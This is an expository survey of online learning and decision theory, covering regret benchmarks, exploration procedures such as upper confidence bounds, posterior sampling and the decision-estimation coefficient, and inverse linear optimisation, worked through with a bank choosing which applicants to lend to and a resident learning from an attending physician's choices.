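# Learning a principal's preferred decision rule when the model of the world is unknown

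## What has to be learned, and from whom

Many people, firms and computer programs repeatedly make the same kind of decision on someone else's behalf. For example, a loan officer rules on applications for a bank, and a doctor picks treatments for a hospital's patients. The *principal* is the party whose preferences determine what counts as a good decision, and the *decision-maker* is whoever picks the action. The decision-maker is willing to follow the rule its principal wants, but the right rule depends on facts that neither party knows at the start, such as which applicants will repay. The decision-maker therefore has to learn while it decides, and much of what it learns comes from its own early decisions, including its mistakes. Computer scientists and statisticians study this problem as online learning. Economists study a related problem in contract theory, where the decision-maker has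 its own interests and the principal has to steer it.

### The parts of the problem

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, illustrate the standard form of the problem with the example of a doctor. In each round she reads a patient's history (the *context*), prescribes a treatment (the *action*) and observes how the patient fares (the *outcome*). She never finds out what the other treatments would have done. Her choice of treatment therefore also determines what data she gets, whereas in ordinary statistics the data have already been collected.

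A *model* is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each outcome for every context and action. The *model class* is the set of models that the decision-maker considers possible. Most of the theory assumes *realisability*, meaning that the true model is in the class. A suitable class lets the doctor use one patient's outcome as evidence about the next. Without a class, the doctor would have to learn about each distinct kind of patient separately. The guarantee that Foster and Rakhlin derive for that approach worsens with the square root of the number of contexts, so it is useless if no two medical histories are alike.

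A *decision rule* is a fixed map from contexts to actions, or to probabilities of actions. A *learning procedure* is an algorithm that uses past rounds to choose the next action, so it may treat the same context differently in March and June. The *designer* is whoever chooses the learning procedure or the incentives, and is often also the principal. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (Gupta and Kamble, 2018) reserves "policy" for the learning procedure, while Foster and Rakhlin use it for the decision rule.

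To score a learning procedure one needs a *benchmark*, some rule or value to hold it against. *Regret* is the total shortfall over all the rounds, whose number T is the *horizon*:

Regret(T) = T × (benchmark's expected payoff per round) − (expected total payoff over T rounds)

Regret is *sublinear* if the average shortfall per round tends to zero as T grows. If regret grows like the square root of T, the average shortfall is about 0.03 after a thousand rounds and 0.001 after a million. If regret is linear, the decision-maker's ignorance keeps causing about the same average shortfall per round, however many rounds pass.

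### A bank with two models

Gupta and Kamble illustrate their work with a bank that has just entered a new market and does not know whether the risk of default rises or falls with age. A version with definite numbers will serve here. The bank lends each applicant an amount x between 0 and 1. Younger and older applicants are equally common. If the borrower repays, the bank gains 0.2x; if the borrower defaults, it loses x. With default probability p, the expected payoff is

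0.2x(1 − p) − xp = x(0.2 − 1.2p),

which is positive only when p is below one in six. Gupta and Kamble let p depend on the size of the loan as well. In this version it depends only on age.

Under model A, younger applicants default with probability 0.05 and older ones with probability 0.30. Model B reverses the two figures. A full loan to a safe applicant is then worth 0.2 − 0.06 = +0.14, and a full loan to a risky one 0.2 − 0.36 = −0.16. Because the payoff is proportional to x, a partial loan is never best, so the bank should lend in full to the safe group and refuse the other. Half of all applicants are safe, so the best rule earns 0.14 / 2 = 0.07 a round. A bank that confuses the two models lends only to the risky half and earns −0.08 a round, 0.15 less than under the best rule.

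| Rule | Payoff per round, model A | Payoff per round, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full loans to younger applicants only | +0.07 | −0.08 |
| Full loans to older applicants only | −0.08 | +0.07 |
| Full loans to everyone | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| No loans | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom two rows, refusing everyone earns slightly more than lending to everyone, and a cautious bank might well start with that rule. But a bank that makes no loans observes no repayments or defaults, so after a thousand applicants it will have learned nothing about who repays, and it will be 70 units behind the best rule.

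### How outcomes separate the models

Suppose the bank lends to a younger applicant, who defaults. Model A gave that event a probability of 0.05 and model B gave it 0.30. The *likelihood ratio* of A to B is the first number divided by the second, 1/6, so this default is evidence for B. Had the borrower repaid, the ratio would have been 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, which is mild evidence for A. When outcomes are independent given the contexts and actions, the ratios from successive loans multiply, and it is easier to add their logarithms. After t rounds the log-likelihood ratio is

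Λ(A, B) = Σ log [ p(outcome | action, context, A) / p(outcome | action, context, B) ],

with the sum running over the t rounds.

How fast this total should grow if A is true depends on its expected increase per loan. That expectation is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of A from B. For an applicant who defaults with probability p under one model and q under the other, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

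If A is true, a loan to a younger applicant adds KL(0.05 ‖ 0.30), about 0.20 in natural logarithms, to the expected log-likelihood ratio. A loan to an older applicant adds KL(0.30 ‖ 0.05), about 0.32, so in this example the loans the bank would rather not make are the more informative ones. A bank that lends to everybody gains 0.26 a round on average, and the expected ratio reaches the equivalent of 1000 to 1 after about 26 loans. The size of the loan does not affect these figures, provided it is above zero, because default depends only on age.

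The two figures, 0.20 and 0.32, differ because KL divergence changes when the two distributions are swapped, so it is not a distance in the usual sense. Foster and Rakhlin contrast it with total variation and Hellinger distance, which are symmetric and bounded. If model B gave younger applicants no chance of defaulting, one default would refute it, and the divergence of A from B would be infinite. Gupta and Kamble rule this out by assuming that every possible outcome has positive probability under every model, at least for loans strictly between 0 and 1.

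The bank cannot test realisability with this arithmetic. If age had nothing to do with default, A and B would both be wrong, but the bank could still end up favouring whichever fit its records better.

### What the decision-maker sees

So far the bank has seen outcomes and known what each was worth to it, and has been uncertain only about the world. Much of the theory of online learning deals with this situation. Its central difficulty, as just described, is that actions that earn well may differ from those that provide information.

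In other cases the decision-maker sees no payoffs at all, only what the principal chooses. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, describe a resident who learns by watching an attending physician. For each patient there is a menu of interventions, each a list of attributes such as effectiveness, side effects and cost. The resident recommends one and then observes the attending's pick. The attending weighs the attributes by a fixed vector w\*, which the resident never sees, and picks the option with the highest weighted sum. Regret uses those same hidden weights:

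Regret(T) = Σ ⟨w\*, (attending's choice) − (resident's recommendation)⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum of the attributes. The resident never observes a single term of this total. What is unknown has changed too. The attributes of every intervention are in plain view, and it is the principal's valuation that the learner lacks. In a close variant the principal compares two options at a time and reports which it prefers.

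Choices alone can leave much of the principal's objective undetermined. Suppose a trainee at the bank knows that model A is true but does not know what a repaid loan earns. She watches a senior officer approve the younger applicants and refuse the older ones. Any gain between roughly 5 and 43 per cent of the loan would produce those decisions, so she cannot learn from them that the figure is 20. She can still copy the officer perfectly. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that where part of the hidden objective never affects the best choice, no learner can infer that part accurately, and the sensible measure of success is the quality of the recommended actions. However, the trainee's knowledge may not be enough for new cases. If a group with a 15 per cent default rate applied, she would not know whether to lend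 to it.

The problem changes again when a separate *agent* with its own interests takes the action. Suppose the bank hands its lending to a broker who earns a commission on every loan and bears no losses. Left alone, he lends in full to everyone, and the bank loses 0.01 a round before paying him. So besides knowing the best rule, the bank must find payments or limits under which the broker wants to follow it.

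*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies a demanding version of this problem. In each round, the agent has a private type that affects both parties' payoffs. The principal announces a mechanism, which specifies how she will act on each type he might report. He reports a type, truthfully or not, and she acts as announced. He then takes an action that she cannot see. She observes her reward and the resulting outcome, but never his true type, his action or his reward. He knows her learning procedure and cares about later rounds, so he may misreport now to mislead her later. The bank in the earlier example did not face this problem. Its applicants might default, but the bank's search for model A did not make model A harder to detect.

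### Regret against which benchmark?

The claim that a procedure "has low regret" is incomplete without a benchmark, and benchmarks vary between papers. Foster and Rakhlin compare the learner with the best decision under the true model. For the bank under model A, this is the unrestricted rule that earns 0.07 a round.

Gupta and Kamble measure regret against the best rule that satisfies a fairness constraint, which limits the difference between two applicants' loans to a constant times the distance between the applicants. They also constrain the learning procedure, so that nobody gets much less than a similar person who applied earlier. Suppose the constraint allows younger and older applicants' loans to differ by at most 0.5. Under model A, the bank then does best by lending 0.5 to the younger and nothing to the older, which earns 0.035 a round. Lending 1 and 0.5 instead would earn only 0.03.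 A bank that settles on the constrained optimum has no further regret, because the benchmark is under the same constraint, but it earns 0.035 a round less than the unrestricted rule, or 35 units less over a thousand rounds.

A third kind of benchmark subtracts a penalty for departing from a *reference rule*, whatever the departure earns. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, score a rule π by

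J(π) = (expected reward under π) − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ reference rule),

where KL divergence now compares the action probabilities of two rules. A single rule maximises this score. It multiplies the reference probability of each action by exp(η × reward) and rescales the results to sum to one. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) treats the same objective with contexts; in both works a smaller η ties the learner more closely to the reference.

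If the reference rule grants or refuses a full loan on the toss of a fair coin and η is 10, the best penalised rule under model A lends to about 80 per cent of younger applicants and 17 per cent of older ones. It has zero regret after the penalty but earns about 0.043 a round, 0.027 less than the unrestricted benchmark. The unrestricted rule earns 0.07 a round but incurs a penalty of 0.069, which leaves it 0.020 below the best penalised score. Each rule therefore has linear regret by the other's measure. Ji and colleagues warn that a procedure whose penalised regret grows only logarithmically might not achieve the best possible ordinary regret.

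When the agent is strategic, two measures of regret can conflict completely. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) studies people who alter their data in response to the classifier that will judge them. *External regret* compares the learner with the best fixed classifier while holding people's responses unchanged. *Stackelberg regret*, named after an economic model in which a leader commits first and a follower responds, makes the same comparison but lets people respond to the alternative classifier. The paper constructs a case in which every sequence of classifiers with sublinear regret on one measure has linear regret on the other. Using one classifier in almost every round leads to external regret of at least 0.15 per round, while using the other leads to Stackelberg regret of 0.05 per round. The designer therefore has to decide which measure matters before choosing a procedure.

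*Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (2024) studies whether a leader and a follower who are both still learning their payoffs can each approach what they would get if both already knew those payoffs. For any pair of learning procedures, there is a game with only two actions per player in which at least one player has linear regret relative to that benchmark. This is because a difference in the follower's payoffs that is too small for the follower to detect in time can make a large difference to the leader. Wu and colleagues use a weaker benchmark because in most cases nobody can compute the ideal one, which is the best procedure the principal could have announced to her forward-looking agent. They instead compare her with the best mechanism for an agent who considers only the current round.

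## Choosing actions that both earn and inform

A bank that always takes the action with the highest expected payoff may never find out which of its models is true. If it gives models A and B even odds, each age group has an average default risk of 0.175, and a full loan is worth 0.2 − 1.2 × 0.175 = −0.01, so the bank refuses everyone. It learns nothing from refusals, so it never changes its mind, and over 10,000 rounds it forgoes 700. Economists call such a decision-maker *myopic*, and computer scientists call it *greedy*.

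The greedy bank may stop lending for good even after a lucky start. It lends to younger applicants only if it gives model A a probability above 0.533, and to older ones only if that probability is below 0.467. Between those values it refuses everyone. If a clerk approves one younger applicant by mistake and she repays, the probability of A rises to 0.576 and the bank begins lending to younger applicants. If the next five borrowers repay and the one after them defaults, the probability falls back to 0.51 and lending stops permanently. When A is true, this exact sequence happens about 3.7 per cent of the time, and other sequences end the same way.

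Economists call this incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that it can happen even to a seller who experiments optimally. His seller chooses between two prices, does not know the demand at either, and values profit today above profit later. With positive probability, a few bad early results lead the seller to abandon the better price permanently, because the expected gain from another trial no longer covers its cost. David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer extended the analysis in 1988 to a general decision-maker who controls a random process with unknown parameters. The decision-maker's beliefs eventually converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Incomplete learning can therefore be the right choice for an impatient principal, but it is the wrong choice for a bank that expects 10,000 applicants and counts them all equally.

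A controller that acts on the best-fitting model, instead of averaging over models, can settle on a wrong one. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, studied such a controller with a finite set of models. At each step it picks the model that best explains the data so far and applies the rule designed for that model. The choice of model converges, but the limiting model only has to predict correctly what happens under its own rule, and it can be wrong about everything that rule never tries. The two-model bank avoids this problem because the best rule under A and the best rule under B each lend to somebody. The problem could arise if the bank also considered a model C, under which both groups default with probability 0.30. The best rule under C is to make no loans, so if C ever fit best, the bank would stop lending and get no more data that could change its choice.

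Greedy choice can also fail without a list of models. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, one treatment always yields a benefit of 1/2, and another yields 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. A doctor tries each once and from then on prescribes whichever has the higher average. One time in four, the better treatment fails on its only trial, and she never prescribes it again. If she could see what both treatments would have done for every patient, the better one would soon have the higher average and she would switch to it.

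### The price of a short test

The remedy for the bank is cheap. It can lend to everyone until the evidence favours one model by 10,000 to 1, and then follow that model's best rule. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, so at the 0.26 a round that such lending yields, the test takes about 35 rounds. Each of them earns 0.08 less than the best rule would, which makes about 2.8 in all. The test might also end with the wrong verdict. But the chance that the evidence for a false model ever reaches 10,000 to 1 is at most one in 10,000, and a wrong verdict costs at most 1,500, so this risk adds no more than 0.15. The bank loses about 3 units instead of 700. (A principal with a strict safety budget might not allow even that.)

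If the bank always sets its threshold at T to 1, the cost of the test grows like log T and is about 4.2 for a million rounds. With only A and B to consider, the bank can avoid this growth by lending at each round to the group that the better-fitting model favours, choosing at random if the models tie. Every loan is then informative, whichever group receives it, and the probability that the false model still fits at least as well after n loans is at most 0.938 to the power n. The expected cost of all the mistakes adds up to a regret below 5 for any number of rounds.

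### When regret has to grow

Whether regret can stay bounded depends on the other models in the class. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) studies a decision-maker who samples from several populations and wants the largest expected total. Sampling one population gives no information about the others. Any procedure that does well there whichever model is true must have regret that grows at least logarithmically in T.

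*Asymptotically efficient adaptive allocation schemes for controlled i.i.d. processes* (Agrawal, Teneketzis and Anantharam, 1989) studies the case of a finite set of models, where one action may provide evidence about many things at once. It considers only *uniformly good* procedures, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T under every model in the class. This excludes a bank's policy of always lending to the young, which has no regret if A is true but is ruinous if B is true. The paper derives a lower bound on the regret of uniformly good procedures and constructs a procedure that attains it.

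The bound turns on what the best rule leaves untested. Let M be the true model. A rival M′ is troublesome if following M's best rule would produce exactly the same observations under either model, although some other rule is best under M′. If there is no such rival, regret can stay bounded, because the best rule itself supplies all the evidence needed. If there is one, the decision-maker can rule it out only by departing from the best rule, and over a longer horizon it has to be surer. Regret then grows like c × log T, where the constant c solves an optimisation problem:

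c = min Σ n(a) × loss(a), subject to Σ n(a) × KL(M(a) ‖ M′(a)) ≥ 1 for every troublesome rival M′.

Here a runs over the possible actions in each context, loss(a) is the loss from using action a once if M is true, and n(a) is the number of times a is used per unit of log T. The decision-maker gathers evidence against every troublesome rival to M with the smallest total loss.

The bank's constants are easy to work out if each group may have a default risk of either 0.05 or 0.30. That gives four models:

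| True model | Risk, younger | Risk, older | Best rule | Troublesome rivals | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.30 | Lend to younger only | D | 0.49 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | Lend to older only | D | 0.49 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | No loans | A, B, D | 0.99 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | Lend to everyone | None | 0 (regret stays bounded) |

Under model C, a loan to either group loses 0.16 on average and adds 0.32 to the expected evidence that the group is risky. Over 10,000 rounds, the bank should make about 28 loans to each group, losing about 9.1 in total, before it stops lending. Under model D, exploration adds no long-run loss because the bank's best rule already tests both groups. Model A had no troublesome rival when B was the only alternative, but it has one once the bank considers that older applicants might be safe too.

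A companion paper by the same authors, *Asymptotically efficient adaptive allocation schemes for controlled Markov chains* (1989), covers systems in which today's action also affects tomorrow's state. Graves and Lai's *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Choice of Control Laws in Controlled Markov-Chains* (1997) allows the unknown parameter to range over a compact space, which may hold infinitely many models. All these results fix the true model and let the horizon go to infinity. They can be poor guides to the first few hundred rounds, when it may be impossible to rule out any model in a large bank. The procedures described next have guarantees for a given finite horizon.

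### Upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound procedure follows a principle that computer scientists call optimism in the face of uncertainty. For each action, the decision-maker calculates the highest average payoff still consistent with the data, then takes the action with the largest figure. The decision-maker loses nothing if that action turns out well, and poor results lower the action's figure until the decision-maker switches to another action.

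In the version that Foster and Rakhlin analyse, there are K actions with payoffs between 0 and 1. After n trials of an action, its upper bound is

average payoff so far + √(2 log(2T²K/δ) / n),

where δ is the accepted probability that any of the bounds ever fails. As long as the bounds hold, the loss in a round cannot exceed the width of the interval around the chosen action's average. A costly action must therefore have a wide interval, and each trial narrows it, so a bad action cannot survive many trials. Summing the widths over all rounds gives a regret of order √(KT log(KT/δ)). No procedure can improve on √(KT) in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

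A simpler alternative, ε-greedy, takes a random action in a small fixed share of rounds and the action that looks best so far in the rest. Its guarantee is of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, because it keeps testing actions that earlier results could have ruled out. At a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

The square root is consistent with the log T of the classical theory because the two describe different situations. If the best action leads each of the others by a fixed margin, then under the same procedure each inferior action adds regret of order log T divided by its margin. The square root covers the worst case, where the margins are so small that T rounds are barely enough to detect them.

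Confidence intervals of this kind are wide because they don't rely on any assumption about how the actions are related. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the margin is still 0.70 after 100 trials and takes about 4,900 trials to fall to 0.10. Learning is much faster with a model class. The optimistic bank evaluates each applicant under the most favourable model it has not yet ruled out. At first, this is model A for a younger applicant and model B for an older one, and in both cases the loan appears to be worth 0.14. The bank therefore lends to everyone until it rules out one model, exactly as in the 35-round test.

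### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, starts from a prior probability for each model. In each round, the decision-maker updates these probabilities, draws one model at random according to them, and follows the best rule for that model. It therefore chooses each action with the probability it currently assigns to that action being the best.

At even odds, the bank follows A's rule and B's rule equally often. It loses 0.075 a round compared with the best rule, slightly less than if it lent to everyone, but it collects only half as much evidence. Once it gives the true model a probability of 0.9, it follows the wrong rule in one round out of ten and loses 0.015 a round. The bank explores less as it becomes more certain, without needing a set threshold. Bad luck cannot permanently stop it from exploring, because at even odds it still lends to half of its applicants.

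Foster and Rakhlin prove that with K actions and T rounds, expected regret, averaged over the prior, is at most √(KT log K). They first bound the expected loss in a round by a multiple of the error in the decision-maker's current predictions, measured on the actions it takes. Then they bound that error by the information the round provides. The total information cannot exceed the uncertainty in the prior, so the losses must shrink.

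Posterior sampling suits a bank with good records from similar markets, because the bank can use them to set the prior. The bank also need not choose a confidence level or know the horizon. But the guarantee assumes that the true model is drawn from the stated prior. A principal that distrusts the prior, or cares about the worst case, has more reason to choose upper confidence bounds, whose guarantee holds under every model in the class.

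### Paying for information

A weakness of both procedures is that they never take an action that is sure to be second-best. Suppose the bank can pay 1 unit for a survey that reveals whether A or B is true. Buying it would limit regret to about 1. But the survey is not the best action in any round under any model, so neither an optimistic bank nor a posterior-sampling bank ever buys it.

Foster and Rakhlin give an example in which ignoring the information an action provides greatly increases regret. There are K ordinary actions, one of which is best, and log₂ K "cheating" actions. Each cheating action yields a reward of zero or less and a noisy reading of one binary digit of the best action's number. With 1,048,576 ordinary actions, the decision-maker can identify the best one by repeating 20 cheating actions a modest number of times to average out the noise, and can then stop exploring. Upper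 confidence bounds and posterior sampling ignore the cheating actions and search the ordinary ones, with worst-case regret of order √(KT) over T rounds.

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, proposed a procedure that puts an explicit price on information. They call it Estimation-to-Decisions, or E2D. In each round the decision-maker first forms an estimate M̂ of the true model from the data so far, using any method of statistical estimation. It then chooses a probability distribution p over decision rules by solving a minimax problem, draws a rule π from p, follows it and records what happens. The value of the minimax problem is the *decision-estimation coefficient*:

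dec(γ, M̂) = min over p, max over M, of the average under p of [ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) − γ × D²(M(π), M̂(π)) ].

In this formula, f_M(π) is the expected payoff of rule π if M is true, and π_M is the best rule under M, so f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) is the regret from following π for one round. M(π) and M̂(π) are the distributions of what the decision-maker would observe when following π, according to M and according to the estimate. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between them, which is the sum of (√q − √r)² over the possible outcomes, where q and r are an outcome's probabilities under the two distributions. It lies between 0 and 2, and it is large if following π would soon show that the estimate is wrong. The number γ sets how much regret one unit of D² offsets. The maximum is taken over every model in the class, so the chosen p has to perform acceptably even under the model least favourable to it.

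For the bank, let M̂ be the even mixture of A and B, which predicts a default risk of 0.175 for everybody. If the bank refuses all applicants, it loses 0.07 under either model and gains no information, so the bracket equals 0.07. If it lends to everyone, it loses 0.08, but the squared distance from the mixture averages 0.032, so the bracket equals 0.08 − 0.032γ. Lending to everyone is therefore better at any γ above 0.31, which breaks the greedy bank's deadlock. The survey would also get credit for the information it provides.

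The regret bound follows in two steps. In each round, regret equals the bracket plus γ times the squared distance between the truth and the estimate. The bracket is at most the coefficient, by the choice of p and because the true model belongs to the class. Summing over rounds gives

Regret ≤ T × (largest value of the coefficient) + γ × (total estimation error).

When the decision-maker loses money, either the coefficient allows for the loss or the estimate was wrong in a way that shows up in the data. An estimator that averages the models' predictions, weighting each model by its likelihood, keeps the expected total error below the logarithm of the number of models. For the bank's two models, that limit is log 2, or about 0.69. At γ = 3.3 the coefficient is zero or negative for every mixture of A and B, so the bank's expected regret is at most 3.3 × 0.69, or about 2.3, however many applicants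 it meets.

For K unrelated actions, the coefficient is (K − 1)/(4γ), and the minimax problem has a simple solution called inverse gap weighting, which gives each action a probability that falls as its estimated shortfall rises. SquareCB, an algorithm for problems with contexts, combines this scheme with an ordinary regression method. Foster and Rakhlin list Uber, the payments company Adyen and the travel company Expedia among the firms documented as using SquareCB or its weighting scheme. In larger problems the minimax step can be hard to compute, and the regret guarantee does not ensure that it can be solved in reasonable time.

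The coefficient compares whole distributions, so it also captures information that average rewards leave out. In another of Foster and Rakhlin's examples, the best action gives a reward of either 0 or 1, and every other action gives a reward spread continuously around 1/2. A single trial is enough to recognise the best action, but a method that uses only averages would need many. E2D's regret here is of order K log K and does not grow with T.

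### What the coefficient settles

A better procedure than E2D might exist, but Foster and Rakhlin limit how much better it could be with a lower bound on regret that holds for every procedure. The bound uses a second form of the coefficient, which replaces the penalty γ with a hard limit by taking the maximum only over models whose average squared distance from the estimate is at most ε². Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, explain that models within this limit mimic the estimate so closely that the decision-maker's actions will not tell them apart, so the decision-maker needs low regret on all of them.

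To prove the lower bound, Foster and Rakhlin take an arbitrary procedure and a reference model, and record how often the procedure uses each rule when the reference model is true. Both its regret and the evidence it gathers depend only on these frequencies. They then look for a second model that differs from the reference only on rules the procedure rarely uses, and under which those frequencies lead to high regret. Because the procedure's observations don't reliably distinguish the two models, it behaves much the same under the second model and incurs that regret. The argument works when ε is about 1/√T, since T observations cannot reliably separate two distributions that are closer than that. It follows that, up to constants and lower-order terms, every procedure has a regret of at least T times the constrained coefficient under some model in the class.

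A refined version of E2D nearly matches this lower bound. Its regret is of order T log T times the same coefficient, plus √(T log N), where N is the number of models, but the coefficient is taken with a limit ε that is about √(log N) times larger. Foster and Rakhlin conclude that exploring according to the coefficient is the best possible approach, and that any remaining gap between E2D and the ideal procedure comes from estimation.

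The refinement can matter because a single weight γ on information sometimes fits badly. Suppose an action with high regret reveals the best of a huge number of alternatives, but succeeds only once in √T attempts. Repeating it until it works incurs regret of about √T. The bound for ordinary E2D is of order T^(3/4) for any γ, while the constrained version achieves √T, up to logarithms. Over 10,000 rounds, the two rates are 1,000 and 100. For most of the classes that Foster and Rakhlin study, however, the two forms of the coefficient behave alike, and the form weighted by γ is easier to turn into an algorithm.

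### The cost of estimating the model

The factor of log N is harmless if N is small. For a class of a million models, log N is 13.8. But if each model in the class has a million adjustable 32-bit numbers, log N is about 22 million. With K unrelated actions, the bound for E2D is of order √(KT log N), which is no better than the trivial bound T until the number of rounds exceeds K times 22 million. Tighter bounds on total estimation error exist for particular classes. For models that are linear in d known features, for example, it grows only like d log T.

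The gap between the bounds also appears in familiar problems. When payoffs are linear in d features, Foster and colleagues' 2021 lower bound is of order √(dT), while the optimal regret is of order d√T. With 100 features, the lower bound is too low by a factor of ten. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) improves the bounds in other respects but explicitly leaves the estimation term unchanged.

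One way to shrink the term is to estimate less, since a decision-maker does not need every detail of the world to choose well. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) studies problems in which each decision unfolds over several steps. Its procedure groups all models that imply the same *value function*, which gives the expected future payoff of each action in each state. The term then depends on the number of value functions instead of the number of models, which can be far larger. An earlier variant of E2D did this too, but relied on optimism to drive exploration. The new procedure explores purely for information, and its coefficient is never larger than that of the optimistic variant. With better estimation methods, Liu and colleagues also lowered regret from order T^(3/4) to T^(2/3) in one group of problems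 and from T^(2/3) to √T in another. They still describe the trade-off between estimation and exploration as largely unsolved.

One can go further and estimate only which rule is best. The estimation term is then the logarithm of the number of rules. But Liu and colleagues point out that the known procedures of this type are built for a world that may change arbitrarily from round to round, and multi-step problems can then require a prohibitive amount of exploration. *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (Chen and Rakhlin, 2025) covers intermediate cases, where the world may change only within limits that the decision-maker partly knows. It derives upper and lower bounds from a single coefficient for problems as varied as private data and corrupted observations. The bounds again differ by the square root of a logarithm in the limit ε, here the logarithm of the number of possible sets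 of limits.

Appel and Kosoy have a wider gap between their bounds, partly because they allow models that give sets of distributions. Their results still determine which classes permit regret that grows like T raised to some exponent below one. A designer can use them to find out whether a problem is learnable at such a rate, but not whether learning will take a thousand rounds or a million.

The designer therefore has to choose how large a model class to use. A small class is quick to learn but may leave out the true model, and a large one takes more exploration and estimation. In ordinary statistics, a procedure can find the right size of class by itself with only a logarithmic penalty. Zhu (2023) proved in *Interactive Machine Learning* that the penalty is in general polynomial when the decision-maker sees only the results of its own actions and has to keep regret low.

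## Learning the rule from the principal's choices

The hospital resident described earlier sees what the attending physician picks but never sees a payoff. Researchers call her problem *online inverse linear optimisation* or *contextual recommendation*. Each option is a list of d attributes. In each round the learner recommends an option x̂ from a menu, and the principal then picks x, the option with the highest weighted sum of attributes under the hidden weights w\*. Regret is again the total of ⟨w\*, x − x̂⟩ over all rounds.

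The resident does not need to explore by making unusual suggestions, because the attending picks the same treatment whatever she recommends. She also sees every pick without asking, whereas a learner that uses up resources with each request must decide when to ask. An optimal pick is more informative than a payoff. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, point out that if a learner sees only noisy payoffs from its own actions, its worst-case regret grows at least like d√T. With the principal's picks, regret need not grow with T.

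### What two choices reveal

Suppose that treatments have two attributes, effectiveness and comfort, with positive weights u₁ and u₂. For the first patient the menu is (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9), and the attending picks the gentler treatment, (0.3, 0.9). It follows that

0.3u₁ + 0.9u₂ ≥ 0.8u₁ + 0.2u₂, so u₂/u₁ ≥ 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

For the second patient she picks (0.9, 0.1) over (0.5, 0.4), so u₂/u₁ is at most 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33. Each choice rules out the weights that would have led to a different one, and the ratio must now lie between 0.71 and 1.33.

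The resident can already handle many new menus. Between (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.3), she should recommend the first, which is better at any ratio above one third. Between (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6), she cannot tell which is better, because the answer depends on whether the ratio is above 1. But a wrong guess would lose at most 0.023 in value if the weight vector has length 1, and the attending's pick will then narrow the range of possible ratios further.

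With two attributes, this reasoning limits the resident's total loss over any number of patients. Positive weight vectors of length 1 form a quarter circle. Suppose that she always uses the vector in the middle of the remaining arc, and that no two options on a menu are more than 1 apart. Whenever she makes a mistake, the pick rules out her estimate and everything on its wrong side, which is at least half of the arc. The loss from a mistake is at most the sine of the angle between her estimate and the true vector. The losses from successive mistakes are therefore at most 0.71, 0.38, 0.20 and so on, and the total stays below 1.5. She may never learn the exact ratio, because the arc stops shrinking if no later menu splits it, but in that case she also makes no more mistakes.

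The resident cannot learn everything about the attending's utility from her picks, however many there are. Sakaue (2026) observes in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* that the picks reveal only the direction of w\*, since doubling both weights changes no choice. Dewasurendra (2026) adds in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* that demonstrations cannot reveal an amount that the utility gives equally to every option on a menu. For example, the attending may think one patient's prospects are far worse than another's, but her picks will not show this if it does not affect which treatment is best.

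How much a choice reveals also depends on the menu. If the attending could choose any point in a disc of radius 1 and chose (0.6, 0.8), that one choice would fix the ratio of the weights at 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* notes that curved menus make the problem trivial in this way. The problem is hard when the menu has corners or separate options, because many weight vectors then lead to the same choice.

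The learner has to do more than explain the principal's past choices. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, point out that a weight vector of all zeros makes every option equally good, so it fits any set of choices perfectly but is useless for making recommendations. This is why regret measures the quality of the recommendations themselves.

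### From √T to d log T

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider posed the online problem in 2017 and obtained regret of order √T. One of their methods is online gradient descent, in which the learner keeps an estimate ŵ, recommends the best option under it, and then adds a small multiple η of x − x̂ to the estimate. If the resident starts with the estimate (1, 0), she recommends (0.8, 0.2) to the first patient. When the attending picks (0.3, 0.9), the resident updates her estimate to (0.75, 0.35), using η = 0.5.

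The proof follows the quantity

r = ⟨w\* − ŵ, x − x̂⟩ = ⟨w\*, x − x̂⟩ + ⟨ŵ, x̂ − x⟩.

The quantity r is the resident's shortfall under the attending's weights plus the attending's shortfall under the resident's weights. Neither term can be negative, so r is at least as large as the regret in that round. Each update reduces the squared distance between ŵ and w\* by 2ηr and increases it by at most η² times the squared length of x − x̂. If no vector is longer than 1 and the estimate starts at zero, the sum of r over T rounds is at most 1/(2η) + 2ηT. With η = 1/(2√T), this bound is 2√T, or 200 after 10,000 patients.

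Gradient descent makes poor use of each pick. The estimate (0.75, 0.35) still ranks (0.8, 0.2) above (0.3, 0.9), so the resident would repeat her first mistake if the same menu came back. Cutting-plane methods instead store the whole set of weight vectors that fit all the past picks and use a central point of that set as the estimate.

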